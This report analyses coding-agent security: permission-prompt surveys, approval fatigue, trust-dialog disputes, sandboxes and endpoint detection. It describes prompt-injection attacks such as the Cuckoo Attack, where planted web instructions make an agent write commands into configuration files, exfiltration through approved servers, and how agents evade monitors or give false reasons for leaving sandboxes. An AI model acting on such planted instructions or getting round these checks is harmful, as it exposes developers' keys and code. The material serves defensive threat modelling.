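Another limitation is that Wu and colleagues did not ask about allowlists, the lists of commands that an agent may run without approval. A respondent with a long allowlist may review every request they receive and still see little of what the agent does.

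Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how people handle the permission requests they do see. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Eight of the 115 had never noticed an agent asking for permission and skipped the questions about permissions, so those results leave out some of the people least likely to review anything.

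Of the remaining 107, who could choose more than one answer, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. On another question, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, so at least a fifth of the sample said this without also saying they read requests carefully. Self-reported attention therefore appears to be a loose measure, and threat modellers should not treat it as proof that someone read the command.

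In the survey, 77% of practitioners checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. *Cuckoo Attack* would prompt the first check but not the second, because it hides the harmful entry in a file edit that the developer asked for. Nearly all practitioners (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, which feels safe because it changes nothing, but an agent with read access can still take in planted instructions or expose a key.

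When asked what they would never grant, 62% of respondents chose access to sensitive data and 56% chose administrator rights. These answers apply to requests whose purpose is stated plainly, and do not show how often the same people would recognise such access inside a longer command.

### Approval fatigue

A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee found that the requests soon looked alike and "stopped caring", and another complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Researchers call this approval fatigue. People pay less attention to each request as the number grows, much as they stop noticing browser warnings they have seen many times.

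Companies that make coding agents can compare these accounts with what people do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully developers review requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer who rejected only the harmful requests would approve 99.9%, while someone who approved everything without reading it would approve 100%. An approval rate of 97% could come from careful users who also reject some harmless requests, or from careless users who occasionally dislike what they see. Telling these groups apart requires knowing what share of the harmful requests they reject.

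Settings provide better evidence of what developers never see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some terminal commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow a general-purpose interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives, and so permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks altogether. These figures record behaviour, so they are more reliable than survey answers on this point, but they cover only one product. Anthropic also published them to justify making auto mode the new default. In that mode, a classifier (an automated check) screens actions, and the user receives far fewer permission requests.

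Developers also use automatic approval more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with its products. As summarised in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, it found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%.

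These two trends are consistent if experienced users stop approving each action and instead intervene when something looks wrong. They would then still be watching the agent while using auto-approval. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

However, developers made most of these interventions for reasons other than security. The most common was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), whereas 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. If a planted instruction leaves the requested task intact, the developer has none of the usual reasons to step in. Developers may also interrupt too late, because a program can copy a key in well under a second.

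Liu and colleagues also argue that most of the editors they tested issue commands too quickly for developers to review. They cite research in which developers needed an average of 4.5 seconds to understand a line of code or a command, and report that most of the editors left less time than that between commands. The argument is plausible, but the titles of the two studies they cite refer to test code and the readability of source code, not terminal commands. A developer may also recognise a familiar command at once and need much longer for a strange one, so a gap shorter than 4.5 seconds does not always make review impossible.

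### Judging the action

Anthropic commissioned an experiment to measure the share of harmful requests that people reject. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it.

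Only 143 testers (13.6%) in this experiment rejected it. This is the most direct evidence against Liu and colleagues' assumption in *Cuckoo Attack* that developers refuse plainly malicious actions shown on the screen.

The true rate could be higher or lower. The testers worked in a study environment with none of their own code or keys at risk, and people may be more careful on their own machines. But the command was clearly dangerous, and an attacker would try to make it look routine. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was arguing that its classifier does better than people. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Simon Willison, who writes about AI tools on his own site, accepts that approval fatigue is real but points out that the other 11% would still have gone through.

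Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. The later group may also have contained more careless people, because testers who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, since they missed about five in six even when they had seen few prompts. Reducing the number of prompts therefore might not be enough to make people good at reviewing them.

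The experiment doesn't separate testers who failed to read the command from those who read it and failed to see the danger. People who don't read requests need fewer or more striking ones, while people who don't understand them need a better explanation. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's remit, which again shows that asking for approval is not enough to prevent such actions.

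Developers may overestimate how well they understand their agents. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73% said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, but almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. The interviewees had to explain themselves at length, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, 63% of survey respondents also doubted that agents always did what they claimed, which is hard to reconcile with full understanding.

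Even an attentive developer can judge only what the agent displays. Liu and colleagues found that most of the agents they tested showed only the title and a shortened address of a web page they had read, not its text. Some summarised the planned work so briefly that the developer could see which settings file was about to change but not what the agent would write to it. From such a summary, even a careful reader cannot tell a safe edit from a malicious one.

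There is some evidence that people engage more when they have something concrete to assess. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review. Neither finding shows that better displays cause better security decisions. People probably reject many plans because they want the work done differently, and developers who inspect diffs may simply be more careful.

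### Whether accepting a trust dialog makes the user responsible

In the workspace trust dialog, developers must decide whether to trust a whole folder before they have seen the agent do anything. Security researchers and vendors disagree about what developers consent to by accepting it.

Adversa AI's May 2026 report *TrustFall* examined four command-line agents. In each, a project's files could start an MCP server as soon as the developer accepted the dialog. The agents' dialogs differed in how much they disclosed.

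| Tool | Mentions MCP servers | Lists each server | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. According to Adversa AI's account of the exchange, Anthropic regards the dialog as the security boundary for everything in the project's configuration, so a program that starts after the dialog does so with the user's consent. A program that started before the dialog would cross that boundary, and Anthropic had earlier fixed a flaw of that kind.

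There are good reasons for this position. Building an unfamiliar project often means running its code, with or without an agent, and any tool has to limit what it protects against. Claude Code's dialog asks whether the user created the project or trusts it, and warns that Claude will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". A developer who answers yes for a stranger's repository has arguably ignored a fair question.

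Adversa AI does not dispute where Anthropic draws the boundary, but objects that users cannot give informed consent to something the dialog leaves out. The dialog's word "here" suggests that the effects stay in the folder, but an MCP server can read login keys and other projects elsewhere on the machine. An earlier version of the dialog warned that the project's MCP settings could execute code, and it gave users the option to trust the folder with MCP servers disabled. Claude Code displays a separate red warning, with refusal selected by default, when a project tries to switch off permission checks. Adversa AI considers the MCP settings more dangerous, yet they trigger no such warning. Anthropic replied that the two settings concern different parts of the system and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence.

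The same disagreement arose over individual approvals later that month. Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) describes a request that looked like a harmless file copy but changed the agent's own settings. Google and OpenAI declined the report, saying the user had explicitly approved the action, and Google classed it as users attacking themselves. Cursor closed it as a duplicate of an earlier report. xAI and GitHub had not replied when Adversa AI published its account.

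Anthropic rejected this report too, holding that a user who accepts workspace trust takes responsibility for the folder's contents. A later version of Claude Code displayed the copy's real destination in the approval request, which Adversa AI presents as an unacknowledged fix. The timing does not prove that the report prompted the change, and Adversa AI found in its own tests that the new display was still incomplete for some sensitive files. However, the change shows that the earlier request lacked a fact the user needed.

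The vendors' argument is weakest when the description of an action omits the dangerous part. A developer who approves an accurate description has at least had the chance to refuse. When the danger is left out, even the ideal user in *Cuckoo Attack* would approve the action, so the approval is little evidence that the user agreed to the danger. Claude Code can also run on automated build servers without displaying the trust dialog, in which case there is no user decision for vendors to cite.

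Adversa AI compared the wording of the four dialogs but did not test whether people refuse more often when the wording is better. Gemini CLI shows that a fuller warning is possible, and users arguably deserve one whether or not it changes their behaviour. But many testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, so many people might also press Enter when shown a detailed list of servers.

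An accepted trust dialog is evidence only that someone opened the folder and pressed a key. It is therefore reasonable to plan for Day and colleagues' "workspace adversary", whose victim has already trusted the malicious repository, even in a team whose developers know the risk well. A vendor's decision about which reports count as vulnerabilities does not settle who is to blame for a theft, and neither the decision nor the blame determines how likely the theft is.

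## What approval prompts, workspace limits and sandboxes stop

Each control in a coding agent covers only some actions, so an attacker can still use the others even when the control works as intended. A careless developer can also defeat an approval prompt by clicking through it. A threat model should therefore state which actions each control blocks, which it doesn't, and the conditions it depends on.

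| Control | What it blocks | What it assumes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command approval | Commands that the developer refuses | The developer sees the whole command and understands its effects | Hidden effects of an approved command |
| Display and confirmation of file edits | Edits that the developer rejects | The agent shows the exact change before saving it | A harmful line that looks like part of the job |
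| Limit to the project folder | Edits elsewhere by the agent's file tools | Nothing inside the folder can endanger the machine | Changes to the project's own code and settings |
| Command allowlist | Unlisted commands running without a prompt | The text of a command shows what it will do | Harmful uses of listed commands |
| Operating-system sandbox | Access beyond a permitted set of files and resources | The sandbox has no serious bugs and covers every relevant tool | Damage within the permitted set |
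| Network restriction | Connections to unapproved destinations | No approved destination can pass data to the attacker | Theft through an approved service |

### Seven checkpoints and nine products

In *Cuckoo Attack*, Liu and colleagues turned the weaknesses they found into seven checkpoints that vendors can apply to their own products:

1. Can the developer see the material that the agent retrieved?
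2. Does the summary of planned work reveal a harmful step?
3. Does the product restrict which files the agent can reach?
4. Does it display file edits in the foreground?
5. Do edits take effect only after the developer confirms them?
6. Can the developer follow commands as they run?
7. Can auto-approval let a harmful command run without the developer's consent?

Only the third checkpoint covers limits on what the agent can do. The other six concern what the developer sees or approves, so a product could pass all of them and still depend on the developer's attention. Liu and colleagues also recommend sandboxing sensitive configuration files, but none of the seven checkpoints covers whether the operating system isolates commands or the product restricts network access.

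In 2025, the researchers tried their attack on nine combinations of agent and editor. The planted instructions told the agent to add a command to the file that lists a project's MCP servers and how to start them.

| Agent and editor | Reach of the agent's file tools | Harmful entry possible by direct file edit | Command later ran | Approvals, strict setting | Approvals, auto-approval on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
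| Cline in VS Code | Whole machine | Yes | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Project | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| GitHub Copilot in JetBrains | Whole machine | Yes | Yes | 4 | No such setting |
| Augment in JetBrains | Project | Yes | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| Cursor | Whole machine | No | No | 3 | 0 |
| Trae | Project | No | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Windsurf | Project | Yes | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| Lingma | Whole machine | No | Yes | 5 | 1 |
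| Zed | Project | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 |

In all nine pairs, the agent could write the harmful entry to the file, using a terminal command where a direct edit failed. The attack worked in all five pairs that restricted the agent's file tools to the project folder, because the relevant settings file is often inside that folder and the restriction usually does not apply to the terminal.

More approval prompts do not necessarily make an assistant safer. A developer is more likely to notice an attack in one prompt that shows the exact line the agent will write than in five that show only "edit the configuration". The table records whether the attack could work, not how often it did. The products and models date from 2025.

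### An approved edit can run a command later

The attack depends on files that look like lists of settings but can contain commands. Liu and colleagues identified eleven such files that developers commonly ask agents to edit. These files configure the editor, define how a build tool assembles the program, or set up a whole development environment automatically.

The planted entry runs only when the developer later restarts the editor or builds the project. The editor or build tool then starts the command, so it doesn't trigger the agent's approval prompts.

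Even if antivirus software deletes the program that the command downloaded, the command stays in the file and can download the program again. Many of these files belong to the shared project, so the developer may pass the command on to colleagues with the next routine update. For planning purposes, permission to write to such a file is the same as permission to run commands.

One remedy is to make the most dangerous files read-only for the agent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists three protected folders in Codex's default mode, including those that hold the agent's own settings and the project's version-control data, which can contain scripts that run automatically. Haugland's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (2026) describes similar protection in Cursor for editor settings and version-control scripts. However, Cursor's published macOS policy exempts rule files and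 skills, so a hijacked agent could still leave instructions in them for later sessions.

Making files read-only does not fully solve the problem, because a developer may want the agent to change one. For example, installing an MCP server means editing the file used in the *Cuckoo Attack* demonstration. If the agent has to ask for an exception, protection again depends on the developer spotting the extra entry.

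Build files are even harder to protect because editing them is part of ordinary programming. Zed warns that an agent inside its sandbox can change a project's build instructions, which then run outside the sandbox when the developer builds the project in a normal terminal. Some editors also run parts of a project's code in the background to analyse it. In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu and colleagues report attacks that succeeded even when the agent had no terminal, by placing harmful operations in source code that developers would later run themselves.

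### Why command rules are a weak boundary

An allowlist matches commands by their text, but the same command can do different things depending on the files it refers to. For example, a command that runs a project's tests runs whatever the test files contain.

Lists of forbidden commands also do little if the agent is allowed to run an interpreter, because most programming languages can start other programs, including the forbidden ones. Zed offered these lists before it had a sandbox, and now recommends them only as a guideline for a well-behaved agent.

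Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes the editor's command rules as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". A rule that marks a command as risky makes the editor ask for approval but does not block the command. The editor may not ask at all, because it can approve commands that it classifies as read-only, or that will run in a sandbox, before it checks the rules.

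Software bugs can weaken the lists further. Liu and colleagues report that in versions of Cursor before 2.3, commands built into the terminal program bypassed the allowlist even when it was empty. Cursor had by then decided against making its lists more detailed. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company instead built a sandbox where commands run automatically without network access, and kept a setting for developers who prefer to approve every action.

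### How a sandbox limits a command

With a sandbox, the operating system enforces the limits. The agent starts a command with a set of permitted files and connections, and the operating system blocks access to anything else. The same limits apply to every program that the command starts. A developer may approve an installer without knowing what it does, but if the sandboxed installer tries to change the list of keys allowed to log in to the machine, the attempt fails.

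On macOS, Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Zed all use Seatbelt, which is built into the system. On Linux, most of them use Bubblewrap, a program that gives a command a restricted view of the machine. Haugland explains that Cursor rejected virtual machines, which imitate a separate computer, because they start too slowly and use too much memory. It also rejected containers on the Mac because they would run only Linux programs.

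A sandbox has to restrict both files and network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gives the reasons:

- Without network limits, a hijacked agent could read a login key and send it away.
- Without file limits, it could change something that runs outside the sandbox and get network access that way.

Claude Code's sandbox lets a command read files, lets it write inside the project, and blocks the network by default. A planted command might therefore read a key but have no way to send it. Denying access to the key is safer, and OpenAI lets Codex users make particular files, such as those containing secrets, unreadable.

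Sandboxes differ in how much of a coding assistant they cover. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* states that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the agent's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session) work directly on the machine. Anthropic considers this insufficient for fully unattended work and recommends putting the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program. Its 2025 announcement said that even a successful injection would be "fully isolated". The current documentation makes the more defensible claim that isolation reduces the impact of a breach but does not eliminate the risk.

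Even the stronger option has gaps. On Linux, Anthropic's separate sandbox program builds its list of protected files at startup, so the list omits files in projects that the agent downloads or creates later in the session. If the agent can write to other places from which Claude Code loads settings, it can also leave a command there that runs without a sandbox at the next launch.

Most of these sandboxes also let the agent request permission to act outside them. Zed shows the developer which extra permissions the agent is requesting and the reason it gives. The reason is useful if it is true, but an agent following planted instructions can give a plausible false one. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges the same weakness in Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it. A persuasive injection or a tired developer's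 click can lead that process to run a command without restrictions.

### Network limits and approved destinations

An agent with no network access would be of little use for many jobs, so vendors let developers approve particular destinations. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company lets its own agents reach expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

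Attackers can steal data through an approved network destination. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine and has to contact Anthropic's servers to function. An outside researcher showed that instructions in a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload other files to those servers using the attacker's key. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was approved, and the files ended up in the attacker's account.

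Anthropic fixed this by adding a check that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credentials. The company now treats approval of an address as permission to use every function available there. The same applies to a code-hosting site or a package registry that accepts uploads. A list of approved addresses should therefore record what an agent can do at each one and under whose account.

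Network limits can also reduce what an attacker can send in. By default, Codex searches OpenAI's stored copy of web results instead of fetching live pages. This makes it harder for a publish-only attacker to change what the agent reads while it is working, although a malicious page may already be in the store. OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

### What vendors have changed since 2025

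At least three of the nine pairs now have a sandbox. Claude Code and Codex, which the 2025 comparison did not include, have one too.

| Tool | Result in the 2025 comparison | Sandbox for commands | Default network access in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Harmful command ran | In preview; the developer or company turns it on | Open |
| Cursor | Harmful command did not run | Introduced from late 2025 | Closed |
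| Zed | Harmful command ran | On by default since version 1.14 | Closed |
| Claude Code | Not tested | Available; the developer or company turns it on | Closed |
| Codex | Not tested | On by default | Closed |

GitHub added isolation to Copilot in stages during 2026. In March, it introduced a quick way to approve everything automatically and suggested using it with the terminal sandbox (GitHub, 2026). In April, it added an optional sandbox for MCP servers on macOS and Linux (GitHub, 2026). In June, it announced a public preview of local sandboxes that focused on shell commands and let companies enforce their own policies (GitHub, 2026).

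A developer who turns on Copilot's sandbox and leaves the other settings at their defaults may see fewer approval prompts, while commands can still send the project's source code to any server. Two Visual Studio Code documents explain why. *Using tools with agents* says that sandboxed commands run without approval because they are already in a controlled environment, and *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* notes that turning on the sandbox does not block outgoing connections. The sandbox does protect some sensitive locations, such as SSH keys, so the risk is greatest for files that commands are allowed to read.

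Some of these changes also do not address the route that the 2025 attack used. Zed's sandbox covers the terminal and the web-fetching tool, but not the file-editing tool, which could insert the harmful entry in 2025. In VS Code, the agent's editing tools also work outside the sandbox. Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* describes a separate approval step for edits to sensitive files, but automatic approval can bypass it. Once a developer trusts a project, MCP servers in its settings can start without another trust prompt.

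Vendors have also fixed individual flaws. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that could run in Claude Code before the user had accepted the trust dialog. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a downloaded project's settings at start-up and ran a command from them before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the user accepts, so the dialog again protects developers who refuse to trust the folder.

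The vendors' pages describe how their controls should work but do not report repeating the *Cuckoo Attack* test, so they do not show how many of the nine pairs would resist it today. Willison (2026) often complains that sandbox products lack thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them, but he praised Anthropic's account as an exception.

### Approval compared with isolation

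Approval is meant to make a harmful action less likely, while isolation limits the damage if it happens anyway. The difference is clearest when the request looks legitimate. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included sending cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repeated runs.

The instructions came from the user, so this was not indirect prompt injection. A publish-only attacker would also have needed a way to persuade the employee. But the exercise shows that a check on the user's intentions can fail, because the user had apparently asked for the action. Blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of reach would have stopped the attack even if nobody recognised the trick.

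Some products use a second model to approve actions in place of the developer. VS Code's "Assisted permissions" mode uses one to judge each action, and Codex can have an automatic reviewer decide on requests to leave its sandbox. This spares developers many interruptions, but as with a human reviewer, a mistaken approval lets the action through. In Codex, at least, the sandbox still limits commands that run inside it, whatever the reviewer decides.

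Vendors report that sandboxes reduce interruptions considerably:

- Anthropic found 84% fewer permission prompts in Claude Code, a figure that its 2025 announcement attributes to use inside the company.
- Haugland reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

Of every 100 interruptions a developer would otherwise have seen, these reductions would leave 16 with Claude Code and 60 with Cursor. The companies counted different events among different users, so the figures do not show that Claude Code's sandbox is better. The Cursor figure may also reflect differences between the jobs that people run with and without a sandbox. Neither figure measures how many attacks the sandboxes stopped.

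Most testers in Anthropic's experiment missed the dangerous command, even early in a session. Isolation is therefore valuable more because it keeps working when a developer approves the wrong prompt than because it reduces the number of prompts.

### Whether isolation gets in the way of development

Strict isolation can break ordinary work because programs need to download packages, contact databases and open local test sites. Developers who find these blocked may turn the sandbox off. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* warns that network restrictions can affect package installation and preview servers, which may help explain why GitHub leaves the network open by default.

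Cursor had a different problem with its agents, which often retried failed commands without identifying the cause or asking for more access. The company changed the error messages to name the restriction and, in some cases, recommend requesting permission. Haugland reports that agents then recovered much more smoothly and scored significantly better on Cursor's internal tests. By February 2026, a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox.

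That is good evidence that a sandbox can support everyday programming on a large scale. But two-thirds of requests on those platforms ran without one, and Haugland does not say how many of those users had tried the sandbox and switched it off. The evidence comes from a company that sells the product and includes no independent measure of how much work developers completed.

Installing packages is a difficult case because it requires network access and may run a stranger's code. The cloud version of Codex first installs the required packages with network access, then removes any stored secrets and runs the agent offline by default. This suits projects whose requirements are known in advance, but it is less convenient when the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another package. A malicious package could still do harm during installation, while the secrets are available.

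Anthropic's experience with Cowork supports part of the objection. The first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and the product became unusable whenever that machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the part that runs the agent out of the virtual machine but kept code execution inside, a change it says had minimal effect on security. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some had to work with other programs on the computer. Those servers are now as unrestricted as any other software the user installs.

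Shipped sandboxes show that developers can work in an isolated environment, provided they can make exceptions. Each exception reopens a route for an attacker, so a team should make exceptions for particular tasks instead of opening the whole network when a download fails. It can also build and test the project inside the sandbox, so that a harmful build file does not run with full access to the laptop.

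Even then, the attacker can reach whatever the team puts in that environment. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs without its own restrictions inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including the Codex login. The source code also remains exposed, because the agent needs to change it to do its job. A sandbox may stop an attacker from using a planted instruction to steal the developer's keys, but still let them add a security flaw to the product, which reaches customers if reviewers miss it.

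## What endpoint defences see when a coding agent runs a command

If a harmful command gets past the agent's own controls, the machine's monitoring software is the remaining defence. Liu and colleagues' *Cuckoo Attack* addresses this software only by assuming that the attacker cannot bypass standard defences such as an intrusion detection system, or operating-system protections such as User Account Control.

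The assumption could be a limit on the attacker, who has no way around the defences and fails if they recognise any step as malicious. It could also be a prediction that the attack will never trigger the defences, because a trusted program carries out each step with the developer's own permissions.

The wording suggests a limit, since it appears in a list of things the attacker cannot do. But the paper presents the attack as a practical threat to developers in general. For developers whose machines run monitoring software, that claim also depends on the prediction, because an attacker who cannot bypass EDR will fail if EDR recognises and blocks the program.

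### The assumption and the test machine

User Account Control does not prompt when a program edits the developer's own settings files, because those edits don't need administrator permissions. Whether an IDS or EDR product raises an alert depends on its rules, its settings and what normally happens on the machine, so only a test can show how it would respond.

Liu and colleagues do not report testing their attack against endpoint monitoring. Their victim machine was a MacBook Air running an AI code editor on an isolated local network, and their description of the setup lists no IDS or EDR. The only operating-system protection they name is User Account Control, a Windows feature that macOS does not have. The attack worked on this Mac, but the demonstration does not show whether monitoring would have detected or blocked it.

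The setup also removed some chances to catch the attack. The researchers redirected the relevant web addresses to their own server, which kept the attack off the public internet but also meant that no outside filter could check the addresses. The follow-up program came from Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks that criminals have long misused and that security products commonly look for. An EDR product might have ignored the planted command and then blocked this program. The finding would still hold, because the command would have run, but the test would have shown at what point a standard product intervenes.

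The paper's definition of stealth requires an attack to leave no visible trace in the interface or in logs, but its comparison of nine products covers the interface and not the machine's logs. Liu and colleagues also claim that a process-monitoring tool would show only the legitimate MCP server. That may be true of a tool that lists the programs running at a given moment. EDR typically records programs as they start, so it may keep evidence of one that has already finished.

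### What EDR records

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool for Windows, to illustrate what endpoint defences record. Sysmon logs each new process and network connection. It can also log each DNS lookup and the program that made it. Commercial EDR products keep similar records that analysts can search.

Endpoint defences record processes as a tree that links each process to the one that started it. The tree can show that an installer opened a shell (a program that runs text commands), but not whether the developer or the agent requested the installation. Many agents run inside the process of an editor or a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. A valid digital signature on that process identifies who made the editor or interpreter, but not what the agent is doing with it.

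File records can show that a program opened a login key. Whether this is suspicious depends on the program. Git, for example, reads these keys whenever a developer uses them to upload work. Connection records show which program connected to an address, but many unrelated services share addresses because they use the same delivery networks.

The delay in *Cuckoo Attack* between the edit to the settings file and the planted command makes the record harder to interpret. EDR may record both events, perhaps days apart, but an analyst who investigates the command will find the editor as its parent process and nothing in the process tree that links the command to the web page the agent read.

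### Why developer machines are hard to monitor

EDR products have long caught unfamiliar malware by its behaviour. A typical warning sign is a document editor that starts a shell, which rarely happens on an accountant's laptop. Similar behaviour is routine on a developer's machine, where package installers download code and run scripts through a shell, and test tools start and stop programs all day. Compilers also produce files that no security company has seen before, so reputation checks have no record of them.

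Coding agents do the same things, often faster. Canale and Soulis explain why this defeats a detector that looks only at behaviour. They describe a running program p by two sets of features:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β(p) is the program's behaviour, such as its process tree and the timing of its connections. ι(p) is identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs a and b are "behavioural twins" if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector f that uses only β has to treat them alike:

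f(a) = f(b)

If a detector can't tell an agent from an ordinary script, it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script. Canale and Soulis call this result trivial, and its importance depends on how many such similar pairs a real machine contains. They also accept that a more detailed behavioural detector might separate agents from scripts, for example by the delay between a model's answer and the next command, but they did not test one.

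An agent may install one package because the developer asked for it and another because a planted instruction on a web page hijacked the agent. Both installations can have the same process tree, agent, installer and registry. Only the package name and the reason for the installation differ. Identifying every agent correctly would still not show which commands the developer wanted.

### An experiment with behavioural detection

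Canale and Soulis measured the problem on one Windows 11 laptop. They wanted to find agents that a company had not approved, so their results are about detecting agents, not attacks. They wrote 12 synthetic agents, most of which kept a connection to a model service and sent harmless commands to a shell. They also ran nine ordinary workloads. Three were identical to agents except that they contacted a service unrelated to AI, and the rest included package downloads and program builds.

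They compared four detectors. One matched the names of known agent programs. Two used behaviour alone and looked for a program that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The fourth, their own open-source tool Agent Detector, combines behaviour with the identity of the service, the machine's configuration and other traces. The table gives the majority result of five runs under an ordinary user account.

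| Detector | Agents found, out of 12 | Ordinary workloads flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known agent programs | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, interpreters only | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The name-based detector missed all the synthetic agents because they were scripts without product names, but it found the commercial agents installed on the laptop. Both behavioural detectors raised false alarms on an npm package installation and on all three twins, which the researchers built to be indistinguishable from the agents. The false-alarm rate was 44% in the full test but falls to one in six workloads without the twins, so the 44% is not an estimate of how often such rules would misfire in a company. The broader behavioural rule also flagged the laptop's code editor, the Windows desktop program and a real copy of Claude Code, of which only Claude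 Code was a correct detection.

Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its performance, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results from the same test, and it missed two of the 12 agents in two of the five runs. They also scanned within seconds of an agent starting, whereas the tool normally scans once an hour. When they scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that worked in short bursts, they detected it 15 times (38%, 95% confidence interval 23% to 54%). For model services on shared delivery networks, the tool could not link a long-lived connection to the service after about five minutes. The detectors' confidence intervals overlap because there were so few test cases, so the experiment is better evidence of where each method fails than of which is best.

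None of the four detectors detected an agent running inside WSL 2, which runs Linux in a virtual machine on Windows. The virtual machine's processes and connections do not appear in Windows' own lists. Canale and Soulis state that agents in containers and other virtual machines are hidden in the same way, but they measured only WSL 2. They did not test any commercial EDR product, and a sensor inside the Linux system could detect activity that a sensor in Windows cannot.

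A team that follows the advice to isolate its agent in a container may also hide it from the laptop's monitoring. The team then needs a sensor inside the container, or at least a record of the files and connections that cross its boundary.

Some EDR products now look for the agents themselves. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint identifies certain local agents when it sees their processes running. This helps a company learn which agents it has, but an approved agent that follows a planted instruction will still be listed as approved.

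### What system calls add

A program has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or send data. These requests, called system calls, show what a program did even if the agent's messages omit it. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this evidence separates attacks from normal work in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*.

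One study ran 4,047 sessions of Claude Code with the model Claude Haiku 4.5, each in a new Linux container, and recorded an average of about 3,500 events per session. It also saved the agent's transcript and the descriptions of its tools. Some attacks arrived through altered MCP servers, files, web pages, stored memory and other retrieved text. Others were malicious requests by the user, which an attacker who can only publish content could not make. A session counted as malicious only if the recorded evidence showed that the attack had taken effect.

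King and colleagues trained or prompted ten detectors on the application evidence (transcript and tool descriptions), on the system calls, or on both. They scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen malicious session above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On kinds of attack left out of the training data, detectors using system calls alone scored from about 0.73 to 0.92. Seven of the ten detectors did best with both kinds of evidence.

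The value of each kind of evidence depends on the attack. These scores are averages over the ten detectors, in tests where the training data included attacks of the same kind.

| Attack | Transcript and tool descriptions | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying secrets quietly to a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reading credentials directly | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Running a planted shell command | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
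| Planting a reference in retrieved text | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

When an altered tool copied secrets to a log, neither the read nor the write appeared in the transcript, but both required system calls. The planted reference changed only text, so it left little trace in the kernel record. A company that collects only endpoint data can therefore expect to miss some attacks on its agents, even with a good detector.

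Collecting both kinds of evidence intrudes on the developer's privacy, because a transcript contains their requests and often private source code. For this reason, Canale and Soulis designed Agent Detector never to read prompts or file contents. They point out that even an hourly record of which agents are running can form a timeline of when someone works.

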